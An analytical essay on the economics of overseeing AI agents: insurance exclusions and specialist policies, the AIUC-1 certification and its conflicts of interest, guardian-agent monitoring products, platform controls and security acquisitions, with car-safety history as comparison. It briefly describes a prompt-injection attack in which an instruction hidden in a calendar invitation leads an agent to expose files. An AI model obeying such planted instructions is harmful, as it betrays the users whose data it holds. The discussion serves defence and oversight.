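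It is unclear how many policies contain an exclusion. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt one, but not all of them have used it. Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those that had filed by April. Its headline overstates the evidence, a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in state filings. A filing gives an insurer the option of using a form, and 48 insurers each filing one form in 49 states would produce about that many records. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them.

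Few companies have claimed for AI losses so far. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described claims as "very limited" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers worry more about many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

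The same danger exists across customers. If an insurer covers 1,000 shops that each have a 2% chance per year of a $1 million loss, and the losses are unrelated, it can expect to pay about $20 million a year and rarely more than $35 million. If all the shops use the same model and a fault would hit them together, the expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of fifty. It therefore needs far more capital to offer the same cover.

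Competition limits how much insurers can exclude. A lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy unattractive because nearly every business now uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

### Where companies can still get cover

Cyber insurers, which cover hacking and data breaches, have mostly clarified how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an August Reuters report, quotes the insurer QBE describing AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE's cyber policy still applies if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident.

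This leaves a gap in coverage for agents. If a thief takes over the refund agent's account and steals $400,000, a cyber policy would probably pay. If the agent misreads the refund policy and gives away the same amount, there is no attacker and no unauthorised access, so the insurer may refuse to pay. Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses from a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed, and for losses from a single model that fails at many companies at once.

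In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks and finds the broadest exclusions in policies for directors and employment disputes. It warns that a company can hold several policies and still have no cover for an accident, and that cover may depend on how the victim's lawyers word the claim. This makes it hard for a vendor to know which losses it should pay to prevent.

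Specialist policies fill some of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for problems such as made-up answers and models that perform worse than promised. In November, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Insurance Business, 2026) announced a policy for smaller companies. But Kenneally says specialist cover is usually narrow, with low limits, and Fenwick says few companies have bought it. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold under state regulators' normal approval rules, replaced the cover that general liability policies had lost.

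The specialists differ in how closely they inspect customers. Testudo promised to avoid invasive and time-consuming audits. It planned to cover companies that use other firms' AI tools, but not, at first, the vendors that build them. Harbor, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk with its own money.

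At equal prices, careless companies would prefer an insurer that doesn't inspect them. That insurer would attract worse risks and eventually have to raise its premiums, and careful companies could then save money by accepting inspection. But some careful companies will also skip inspection to save time, and the insurer that inspects could struggle to win customers before its prices fall.

No large insurer appears to require specific agent controls, such as spending caps or human approval, as a general condition of its ordinary policies. This may be partly because the industry doesn't yet know what to require. Sasha Romanosky of the research institute RAND told Reuters that people are still discovering how autonomous systems work and which controls would contain them. The clearest requirements come with specialist cover linked to AIUC-1, a private standard for agents.

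The usual cybersecurity checklist wouldn't help insurers much. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that in 329 of them, or 92%, no standard control would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm. A second login step can show who is using an account, but not whether an authorised agent issued the right refund. Public incidents are a poor sample of insured losses, since a lawyer's made-up citation makes the news and a wrong refund rarely does. Kenneally judged the incidents herself, and her company benefits if insurers need new kinds of evidence. Still, the result fits how agents often cause harm, which is by using access that somebody deliberately gave them.

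### Whether cyber insurance made companies safer

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent. For years insurers assessed customers through long questionnaires, and in 2019 and 2020 they failed to foresee a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Insurers then doubled or tripled many premiums. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that they have since agreed on some controls to require. These include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack.

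Whether these requirements reduced losses is much less clear. Trout's main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. It was 32.4% in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level.

A loss ratio can fall without any improvement in security. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims has a ratio of 70%. If it doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 35%. Trout says premiums have also returned to their earlier level, which suggests that claims fell from their peak. But Trout blames the peak on the pandemic, and if that is right, claims might have fallen without the new requirements. Insurers also exclude many large losses, which keeps the ratio down however many attacks succeed.

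A better study would compare companies whose insurers already required multi-factor authentication with similar companies whose insurers didn't yet, much as Boomhower compared oil producers before and after they needed bonds. Even if multi-factor authentication works well, requiring it could achieve little, for example if most customers were about to install it anyway.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers did little to reduce cyber risk. Their first reason is that insurers lacked data. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies mostly didn't have to report attacks, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods.

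Insurers also couldn't measure how well a customer protected itself. A questionnaire may show that a company uses encryption but not whether the company has set it up properly. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Suppose two vendors each have $10 million in revenue, and their chances of a $1 million loss are 1% and 2%. An insurer that can't tell them apart and aims for a loss ratio of 50% charges each $30,000. If it could tell them apart, it would charge the careful vendor $20,000 and the careless one $40,000.

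Competition kept the assessments shallow. Brokers and customers preferred a light process, so an insurer that wanted a detailed inspection risked losing business to one that only sent a form. This race to the bottom among insurers resembles the pressure on SOC 2 auditors.

Finally, insurers often didn't know which safeguards worked. After an attack, the insurer supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, who sometimes prefer not to record which controls were in place because the other side could use that record in court. Trout agrees that this happens and adds that lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

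Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI, except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and frequent enough for insurers to collect good data. A refund agent's mistakes are also frequent, but mostly private. An insurer could get plenty of data on them from the agent's logs, but very little from reported claims.

### Trout's reply

Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents. But Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC didn't fund it. Trout accepts that insurers struggle to price each company's risk but thinks they can still reduce harm.

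Insurers don't have to wait for accidents to get data on an AI system, because they can test it cheaply by attacking it. Nuclear insurers couldn't test power plants this way, yet Trout reports that their 1970s estimate of about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form.

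This argument is strong for faults that show up in tests, such as an agent revealing addresses when a customer asks cleverly. It is weaker for faults that appear once in many thousands of tasks or only when many agents work together. The nuclear record shows that insurers can judge the risk of a whole industry quite well, but that is easier than telling a safe reactor from an unsafe one.

Trout also argues that even a crude premium based on revenue can discourage excessive use of AI, because a company that uses AI more pays more. For the two vendors in the example, though, a $30,000 premium is only 0.3% of revenue, too little to discourage either of them. The effect would matter for a developer whose model could do billions of dollars of damage, but Trout reports that insurers are already reluctant to cover OpenAI and Anthropic against multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

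Trout proposes covering such risks through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each member would lose money if another caused a disaster, so all would have a reason to insist on safeguards. The nuclear industry has a mutual and a shared pool of insurers, and Trout credits them with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. Public regulation of nuclear plants was also strict during those years, so we can't tell how much the insurers contributed.

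Without government action, the more likely outcome is that the largest companies insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already own subsidiaries that do this, but these answer to the parent company and so can't act as an independent check. Smaller rivals would have to pay very high premiums or go without cover. Compulsory cover could fix this, but Trout warns that a badly designed requirement could itself become a moat for richer companies.

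Both sides think that insurers struggle to set a premium that reflects one company's safety, and both want laws that require companies to report more. They disagree mainly about whether conditions of cover can make up for weak pricing. That depends on whether insurers know which conditions to set, and whether they enforce them when a customer could switch to another insurer.

### AIUC-1

AIUC builds the conditions into a standard. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman and including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $40 million.

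Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, according to a consultancy's listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the six areas they cover. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. For a refund agent, each area might raise questions like these:

| Area | Question about the refund agent |
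|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Can it reveal another customer's address? |
| Security | Can a customer's message trick it into ignoring its instructions? |
| Safety | Does someone review harmful answers, such as bad advice about a cracked kettle? |
| Reliability | Does it invent refund rules or use tools it shouldn't? |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for it, and what is the plan if it fails? |
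| Society | Could someone use it to attack other companies' systems? |

The first certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor chooses which agents to certify.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
3. AIUC helps the vendor fix what is missing.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with test scenarios.
5. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

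The audit is yearly, and the technical tests are repeated at least every quarter. This schedule suits agents better than a yearly SOC 2 audit because a vendor may change the underlying model several times between audits. The standards body BSI also audits companies for AIUC-1, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional approval to do so. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises certified companies in a public registry.

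The voice AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to have a live insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents for other businesses, for tasks such as customer support and sales. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and the results persuaded "leading insurers" to cover what the agents do for ElevenLabs' customers.

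If a fault appeared once in 10,000 attempts, 5,000 tests would have about a 39% chance of finding it, and four such rounds would have an 86% chance. These odds are much better than those of a benchmark with a few hundred runs, if the tests include the situation that triggers the fault. But a test can't show how three million agents behave once customers have added their own instructions and tools.

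The policies' limits are small compared with the losses AIUC has in mind. AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the idea that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would pay a quarter of that. If ElevenLabs had the maximum cover, it would have about $17 per agent. The total would be plenty if a few agents made mistakes, but not if a fault affected most of them at once.

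### When the insurer also writes the test

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser considers a certificate useful evidence but finds weaknesses in the scheme. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors decide what counts as one and which to submit. A vendor could submit an agent that answers questions about delivery times and leave out the one that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered, and to also ask for the latest quarterly test.

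The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, as they do for SOC 2. AIUC's own tests limit the harm a lenient auditor can do, since the auditor can't change the test results. But parts of the standard depend mainly on documents, and a lenient auditor could do more harm there.

Zeltser considers the third weakness the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. It also helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests them, whereas a SOC 2 auditor must not have designed the controls it examines. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

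AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes a loss. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying a vendor, and passing an unsafe agent adds $200,000 a year to expected claims. If AIUC bears 10% of the claims, its share is $20,000, and it still profits from passing the agent. It would lose money only if it bore more than 25%. AIUC says that large insurers back its policies, so they may carry most of the risk, which would give them more reason than AIUC to check its tests.

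The founders' answer applies only to vendors that buy the insurance. If a vendor gets the certificate to satisfy a customer and buys no policy, AIUC earns the fee and bears no losses, though a scandal could hurt its reputation. AIUC's incentives would be much easier to judge if it published the share of losses it bears and the number of certified agents without insurance.

Sharing losses also does little to protect outsiders, because an insurer pays nothing for harm that never becomes a claim. Outsiders can still benefit incidentally, since a check that stops an agent from leaking a paying customer's address will usually protect a gift recipient's address too.

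Certification alone is unlikely to be a moat, because a rival can get it in a month or two. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek it would be demand from buyers, which would make it an entry requirement. A long record of few claims would be harder to copy. After five years without a serious loss, a vendor might be able to buy $50 million of cover when a new competitor could get only $5 million, and a bank that insisted on the higher limit would have to choose the established vendor. That could reward good oversight for years, but it would also shut out a newcomer that hadn't had time to prove its agent was safer.

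## Independent oversight products and controls built in by platforms

An agent vendor that needs better oversight to satisfy an insurer or win a customer doesn't have to build all of it. It can use controls built into the cloud platform where it builds and runs its agents, or buy a product from a specialist. As oversight becomes standard, the savings from it could go to the shop that deploys the agent, the agent vendor, the platform or the specialist.

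### Guardian agents

Gartner (2026) uses the term "guardian agent" only for AI tools that supervise AI agents, so an AI tool that searches a company's network for hackers doesn't count. Gartner (2025) describes three uses for guardian agents. For the refund agent, a reviewer would check its replies to customers for accuracy, a monitor would track its refunds so that someone could follow up, and a protector would block a bad refund or take away a permission.

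Gartner's February 2026 Market Guide says companies need independent guardian agents across all their platforms, a view Orchid Security quoted in The Hacker News. According to an unofficial summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, the reason is that each platform's safeguards work only within its own cloud. Gartner also expects independent products to overtake the platforms' own in capability and market share.

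In June 2025, Gartner expected guardian agents to make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Eight months later, its Market Guide put the figure at no less than 6%, or over $3 billion a year, according to the unofficial summary. If both forecasts measure the same thing, Gartner roughly halved its estimate. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports a forecast that guardian agents will account for 5% to 7% of companies' spending on agents in 2028, up from less than 1%. At IDC's average of $117,558 a month for running agents, that would be about $5,900 to $8,200 a month.

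These forecasts come from one firm, Gartner, which named the category itself and sells advice to both technology suppliers and their customers. Most guardian agents were still prototypes or pilots when Gartner published the guide. It advises companies to start with agents that only watch and raise alerts, then phase in ones that act.

### What the platforms include

The large platforms already offer many of these functions, often at very low prices. The table draws on Microsoft's licensing FAQ, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. A token is a word or part of a word.

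| Product | Free or part of another subscription | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | A register of agents, basic usage figures, and the power to block or delete an agent | $15 per user per month for policies, threat blocking and protection against data leaks |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Agent identities, for agents that use Amazon's runtime or gateway | $0.000025 to check an action against rules; $0.0024 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.012 per 1,000 written when an AI model evaluates the agent |
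| Google Model Armor | Screening of 2 million tokens a month; Gemini Enterprise subscriptions include it | $0.10 per additional million tokens |

Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and makes five tool calls for each. Amazon would charge $12.50 a year to check all 500,000 calls against the shop's rules and $2.50 to pass them through its gateway. Having a model evaluate every refund, with 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, would add $1,080. Google would screen the same amount of text for about $31. The shop would spend far more on people to write the rules and deal with the alerts.

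These cheap checks can be well designed. Amazon's rules run outside the agent's code and so are independent of it, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The shop's security team can write a rule in plain English, which the service converts into a formal policy language, and can change the rule without modifying the agent.

Model developers are adding controls too. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose AI testing tools had users at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI plans to build automated security testing into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. Anthropic has bought Opaque, whose hardware-based technology protects sensitive data while an AI system works with it, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026).

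When a platform supplies controls cheaply, an agent vendor has no excuse for leaving them out, but it gains no lasting advantage by adding them because its rival can do the same the next day. In the two-vendor game, oversight cost 10. If a platform supplies it for 1, a vendor should add it even when it saves buyers only 2, provided it doesn't reduce the vendor's sales.

### How a free control affects a specialist

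A specialist has to charge for its product, and a free control on the platform reduces what customers will pay for it. Suppose the specialist's product would save a shop $50,000 a year and costs $15,000 a year to supply. The platform then adds a basic control at no extra price and later improves it. The specialist's product does everything the basic control does and more.

| Per year | No platform control | Basic control | Improved control |
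|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from the platform's control | $0 | $30,000 | $38,000 |
| Extra savings from the specialist's product | $50,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Specialist's cost | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Specialist's largest possible profit | $35,000 | $5,000 | None |

The platform's basic control is worse than the specialist's product, but it cuts the specialist's profit by six-sevenths. Once the platform improves the control, the specialist can't cover its costs and gives up. This isn't wasteful in itself, since nobody should spend $15,000 to save another $12,000.

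The shop gains most of what the specialist loses, as long as the shop could easily change platforms. If moving would cost the shop $40,000, the platform could raise its other prices by $30,000 and take back everything the shop saves with the basic control. The platform also has less reason to keep improving the control once the specialist has gone.

Some Microsoft customers pay less with its agent control product, Agent 365, than without it. Microsoft's E7 bundle includes Agent 365 and costs $99 per user per month. SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) lists the separate prices of the other parts as $60 for the E5 office and security suite, $30 for the AI assistant Copilot and $12 for Entra Suite, which controls access, for a total of $102. A company that wants all three therefore saves $3 per user per month by buying the bundle. A specialist that charges $10 per user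 per month would cost a company with 1,000 such users $120,000 a year, and would have to justify that whole amount by what its product does better.

The specialist can compete more easily for other customers. To buy Agent 365's premium controls for office staff, a company generally needs E5 or two of Microsoft's security suites. A company on a cheaper plan would have to upgrade first, so the controls would cost it much more than $15 per user.

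### Why security companies are buying the specialists

Larger companies have bought many of the specialists. The 2025 prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. The others come from *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (Deutscher, 2026), *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), and *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026).

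| Date | Buyer | Startup | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | $200 million (reported) |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | $495 million (reported) |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million |

The four startups in the table that were acquired in 2026 sold for a total of about $1.4 billion. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that companies would spend about twice that, $2.8 billion, on all products for securing AI this year. The buyers are partly paying for growth, since Gartner expects the market to reach $7.7 billion in 2028.

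A high acquisition price doesn't show that a startup had a moat. Suppose a specialist has 100 customers and would be worth $100 million on its own, but a security company could sell the same product to its 2,000 existing customers and earn an extra $800 million. Any price between those figures makes both sides better off, and the lasting advantage is the buyer's customer base. For Zenity's investors, including those who put in $125 million in August, such a sale may be just as good as a moat.

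F5's explanation of the Zenity deal fits this. Traffic between agents and the systems they use passes through F5's equipment. Otto describes an attack in which a criminal hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. An agent reads the invitation, follows the instruction and exposes files, although it had permission for every step. Zenity's software learns what each agent is supposed to do, and F5's equipment can block the hidden instruction while the agent keeps working. F5's product chief wrote that F5 lacks that context on its own, and that Zenity on its own can enforce limits only as far as its connections to other companies' platforms allow.

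The platforms and established security companies may keep much of the market. Gartner expects major vendors to hold their lead in AI governance platforms and in gateways, which filter the traffic between agents and other systems, because these products build on software that customers already have. Startups are more active in protecting AI applications and controlling how staff use AI, and Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of these startups. This fits its prediction that independent products will win, because a large security company can still be independent of the platform that runs the agent.

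But a sale can end a product's independence. OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo, a tool that companies can use to test agents built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it will keep developing the open-source version, so customers can still inspect the code, but OpenAI would decide what to improve first. Security companies also sell their own agents. According to SecurityWeek's *M&A Tracker*, Check Point bought the team and technology of the testing startup Deepchecks partly to validate autonomous security agents, so it would be checking agents on its own platform.

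Ownership of oversight vendors can change quickly. The unofficial summary of the Market Guide lists Zenity, Entro, Virtue AI and Astrix among the vendors, and within ten months all four had been the subject of a takeover. *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* (Kerravala, 2026) describes how Fortinet bought Virtue AI. *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* (Kovar, 2026) covers several purchases, including Cisco's move to buy Astrix. A customer that pays extra for independence should ask for the right to end its contract if an agent vendor or model developer buys the oversight vendor.

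### Is an independent supplier better?

Gartner bases its argument on the premise that a platform can't control what happens outside its own products. Suppose a shop runs refund agents on three platforms. A customer who paid $200 for a kettle asks each agent for a refund, and each platform approves because it has a record of only one request. A check across all three platforms would show that the shop was about to pay $600.

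The shop could also prevent this without an independent overseer by making its payment system block a second refund for the same order. Some platforms' controls also cover other companies' products. Google's Model Armor can screen text for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Microsoft's register can include other companies' agents, although the depth of its premium controls varies. Independent products also have gaps. Orchid points out that a gateway monitors only the traffic that passes through it, and that staff may bypass it.

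A platform often sees more of what happens within its own products than an outsider does, and it can stop an action before it happens. The case for independent oversight products is therefore strongest for a company whose agents work across several platforms, and quite weak for a shop with one refund agent on one platform.

A second reason to want an independent supplier is that a vendor or platform gains by underreporting its failures. If a dashboard shows 50 wrong refunds when there were 500, the customer is more likely to renew. This argument is about incentives, and testing whether vendors or platforms do underreport would require comparing their counts with an outside count for the same agents, as the back-checks in Gujarat did for pollution.

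Independent overseers, unlike platforms, gain by making small problems look serious, because their customers pay them to find problems. Many of the alarming surveys about AI agents come from companies that sell protection against those agents.

Using one supplier also makes it clearer who is responsible. Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month "E7" tier for Microsoft 365 Enterprise* quotes Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, as saying that customers want "one trusted solution" instead of several tools stitched together. Althoff is selling that solution, but the point is reasonable. If an agent leaks an address, the agent's vendor and a separate oversight vendor can blame each other. A single supplier has no other vendor to blame, although it may hold most of the evidence about its own mistake.

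The third premise is that an overseer built on the same model as the agent may share its errors. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 of its 100,000 refunds wrong. An overseer with unrelated weaknesses that misses 10% of these errors lets 100 through. But if the overseer and agent share a model, and both make the same mistake about the refund policy in half of the 1,000 cases, the overseer misses those 500 plus 10% of the other 500, for a total of 550.

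But buying oversight from a separate supplier doesn't guarantee that a different model does the checking. A specialist may use the same model as the agent vendor, while a platform that offers several models can check an agent with a different one. Fixed rules avoid this problem. According to the unofficial summary, Gartner recommends trying them first, then statistical monitoring, then judgment by a language model. Buyers worried about shared errors should ask any supplier which model does the checking.

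Any extra tool also adds work and risk. Gartner's analysts warn that guardian agents could introduce errors and weaknesses, and that companies need to monitor them and keep tamper-proof logs of what they do. A hacker who takes over an overseer with wide access may reach more systems than by taking over a single agent. If the overseer is out of service 0.1% of the time, then for about nine hours a year the shop must either stop paying refunds or pay them unchecked.

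Delay is less of a problem for some products. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports the Fiddler maker's claim that its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. At that rate, ten checks in a row would add less than a second, which few people waiting for a refund would notice.

On balance, independence matters more for gathering evidence than for blocking actions. Blocking works best close to the agent, where the platform has the advantage, but a count of the agent's failures is more credible from someone who doesn't profit from a low number. A shop could let its platform block bad refunds and pay a separate firm, with no power to stop the agent, to check 1,000 refunds a year against the shop's payment records. At $4 per refund, the cost of a clerk's review in the earlier example, this would cost $4,000 a year.

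### Which advantages rivals can't copy

Data on past attacks is hard to copy. Suppose one overseer watches 10 million agent tasks a day and another watches 1 million. If an attack appears once in 10 million tasks, the first will see it about once a day and the second about once every ten days. The first can therefore protect its customers several days sooner, and its rival can't catch up without more customers. This is why F5 plans to train Zenity's software on the traffic F5 sees. But the advantage belongs to whoever sees the most traffic, which may be a platform or a large security company. It also fades as attackers change their methods and researchers publish what they know. Zenity's own researchers, for example, help lead the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a public list of the main risks.

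Connections to many platforms are a weaker moat. They take time to build, and Gartner notes that platforms still lack standard interfaces. A specialist with fifty working connections therefore has a lead over one with five, but that lead will shrink as rivals build the same connections, and faster if the industry agrees on a standard. The advantage a platform gets from its connection to its own products lasts longer, because the platform controls how much outsiders can see.

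Switching costs protect a supplier even when rivals have copied its product perfectly. If replacing an oversight product would cost a shop $40,000 in new rules, tests and training, a rival with an identical product has to be at least that much cheaper over the life of the contract to win the shop's business. Amazon's policy language is open source, which should make the shop's rules easier to move, but the shop's logs and staff training would still tie it to Amazon. Switching costs favor the supplier that arrived first, regardless of its product's quality. Suppliers expect this advantage, so they may give up much of the future profit in early discounts to win new customers.

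Certificates such as AIUC-1 offer little protection from competitors, who can earn them quickly. A reputation for honest reporting takes much longer to build. It can also be worth more to a specialist than to a platform, because an insurer or a court has more reason to trust a failure count from a company that doesn't sell the agent. To keep that advantage, the specialist has to report failures its customers would prefer to hide, and its owners have to turn down buyout offers from the companies whose agents it checks.

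## Industries where safety was sold and where it was cut

The market for overseeing AI agents is only a few years old, so it is too early to tell which advantages last or what firms eventually lose by leaving out controls. Makers of cars and aircraft have faced similar choices for decades. The results depended largely on whether buyers could see the safety measures, who got hurt when they failed, how fast rivals could copy them, and whether a law or an insurer set a minimum.

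### Ford's safety campaign

In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 cars with a safety package called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Seat belts and interior padding were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. But by March its new advertisements promoted styling and performance instead. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

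In *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) tested that conclusion against sales figures. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away. Keeping its share was a fairly good result for Ford, because GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had hardly changed its cars.

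Ford's sales figures don't show that safety sold cars. The company dropped the safety theme halfway through the model year, so the annual figures mix two campaigns. Its market share then rose to 30.4% in 1957, when it was advertising styling and performance again. Some Ford officials believed the safety campaign had helped sell about 200,000 more cars than expected, but that estimate depends on how accurate the forecast was.

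Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though another count puts belts at about 11%. In their first years, automatic transmission had attracted 25% of buyers, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4%. The comparison slightly overstates the demand for safety, since an automatic transmission cost far more than $16. Still, Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month, and it couldn't keep its dealers stocked. It supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it made no direct profit on them.

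At least six buyers in seven did without belts, even though a belt protects the person who pays for it. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out of the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, but many people thought it would make them safer. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that many customers removed the belts from their cars. The carmaker Nash fitted 40,000 cars with belts in 1949 and later found that only 1,000 belts had been used. Buyers can therefore undervalue protection that they can see and would benefit from.

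Rivals copied Ford quickly. GM had said it wouldn't offer belts, but it was offering them by late autumn. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in early 1956, 26 failed, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' association, in which GM had the most influence, had opposed an independent standard as premature. GM had copied the selling point without all of the protection, and a driver comparing lists of options couldn't tell whether a belt would hold. An agent vendor could do the same by advertising human approval but giving its reviewers five seconds per request.

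Ford executives blamed poor sales for the end of the campaign. Critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, said GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes made driving less appealing. If so, GM wanted the kind of agreement that both vendors in the two-vendor game would welcome once oversight became an entry requirement.

Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed the adoption of seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That figure is Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives a year multiplied by ten, and it assumes that everyone would have worn a belt. If only one driver in forty had worn one, as the Nash figures suggest, the number would be closer to 5,000.

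### Volvo's open patent

Nils Bohlin had worked on aircraft ejection seats before Volvo hired him to design a belt for cars. His design joins a strap across the hips to one across the chest and anchors both low beside the seat. Volvo began fitting it as standard in 1959, starting in the Nordic countries. Volvo says it immediately made the design available to all carmakers under what it calls an "open patent", meaning anyone could use it free of charge.

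A patent is one of the few ways to stop rivals from copying a safety feature. In the two-vendor game, when e = 4 and s = 8, a vendor gains 12 from oversight that costs 10. If its rival owned the patent and charged more than 2 for a licence, the vendor would leave oversight out. The rival would then earn 102 instead of 94, but only one of the two products would be safe. Volvo gave up this kind of moat, which benefited other companies' customers.

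The belt still spread slowly, as the title of the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* suggests. Since the design was free, licence fees can't have been the main obstacle. Volvo is still known for safety, and that reputation may have been worth more than the patent. But Volvo has promoted safety for decades, so it is hard to say how much of the reputation came from the belt.

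### Crash ratings and the law

A buyer can see whether a car has seat belts, but not how its frame will behave in a crash. The US government began publishing crash test results in 1979, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, began rating cars in its own frontal crash test in 1995. Ronan reports that the insurer Liberty Mutual and a belt manufacturer asked Cornell to study crash injuries as early as 1951, and that by 1955 at least one insurer took 10% off the premium of anyone who installed two or more belts. For a driver paying $100 a year, the discount would have covered $32 worth of belts and installation in just over three years.

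Insurers pay many of the costs when people get hurt, so the institute has good reason to be strict. Unlike a SOC 2 auditor, it also doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines.

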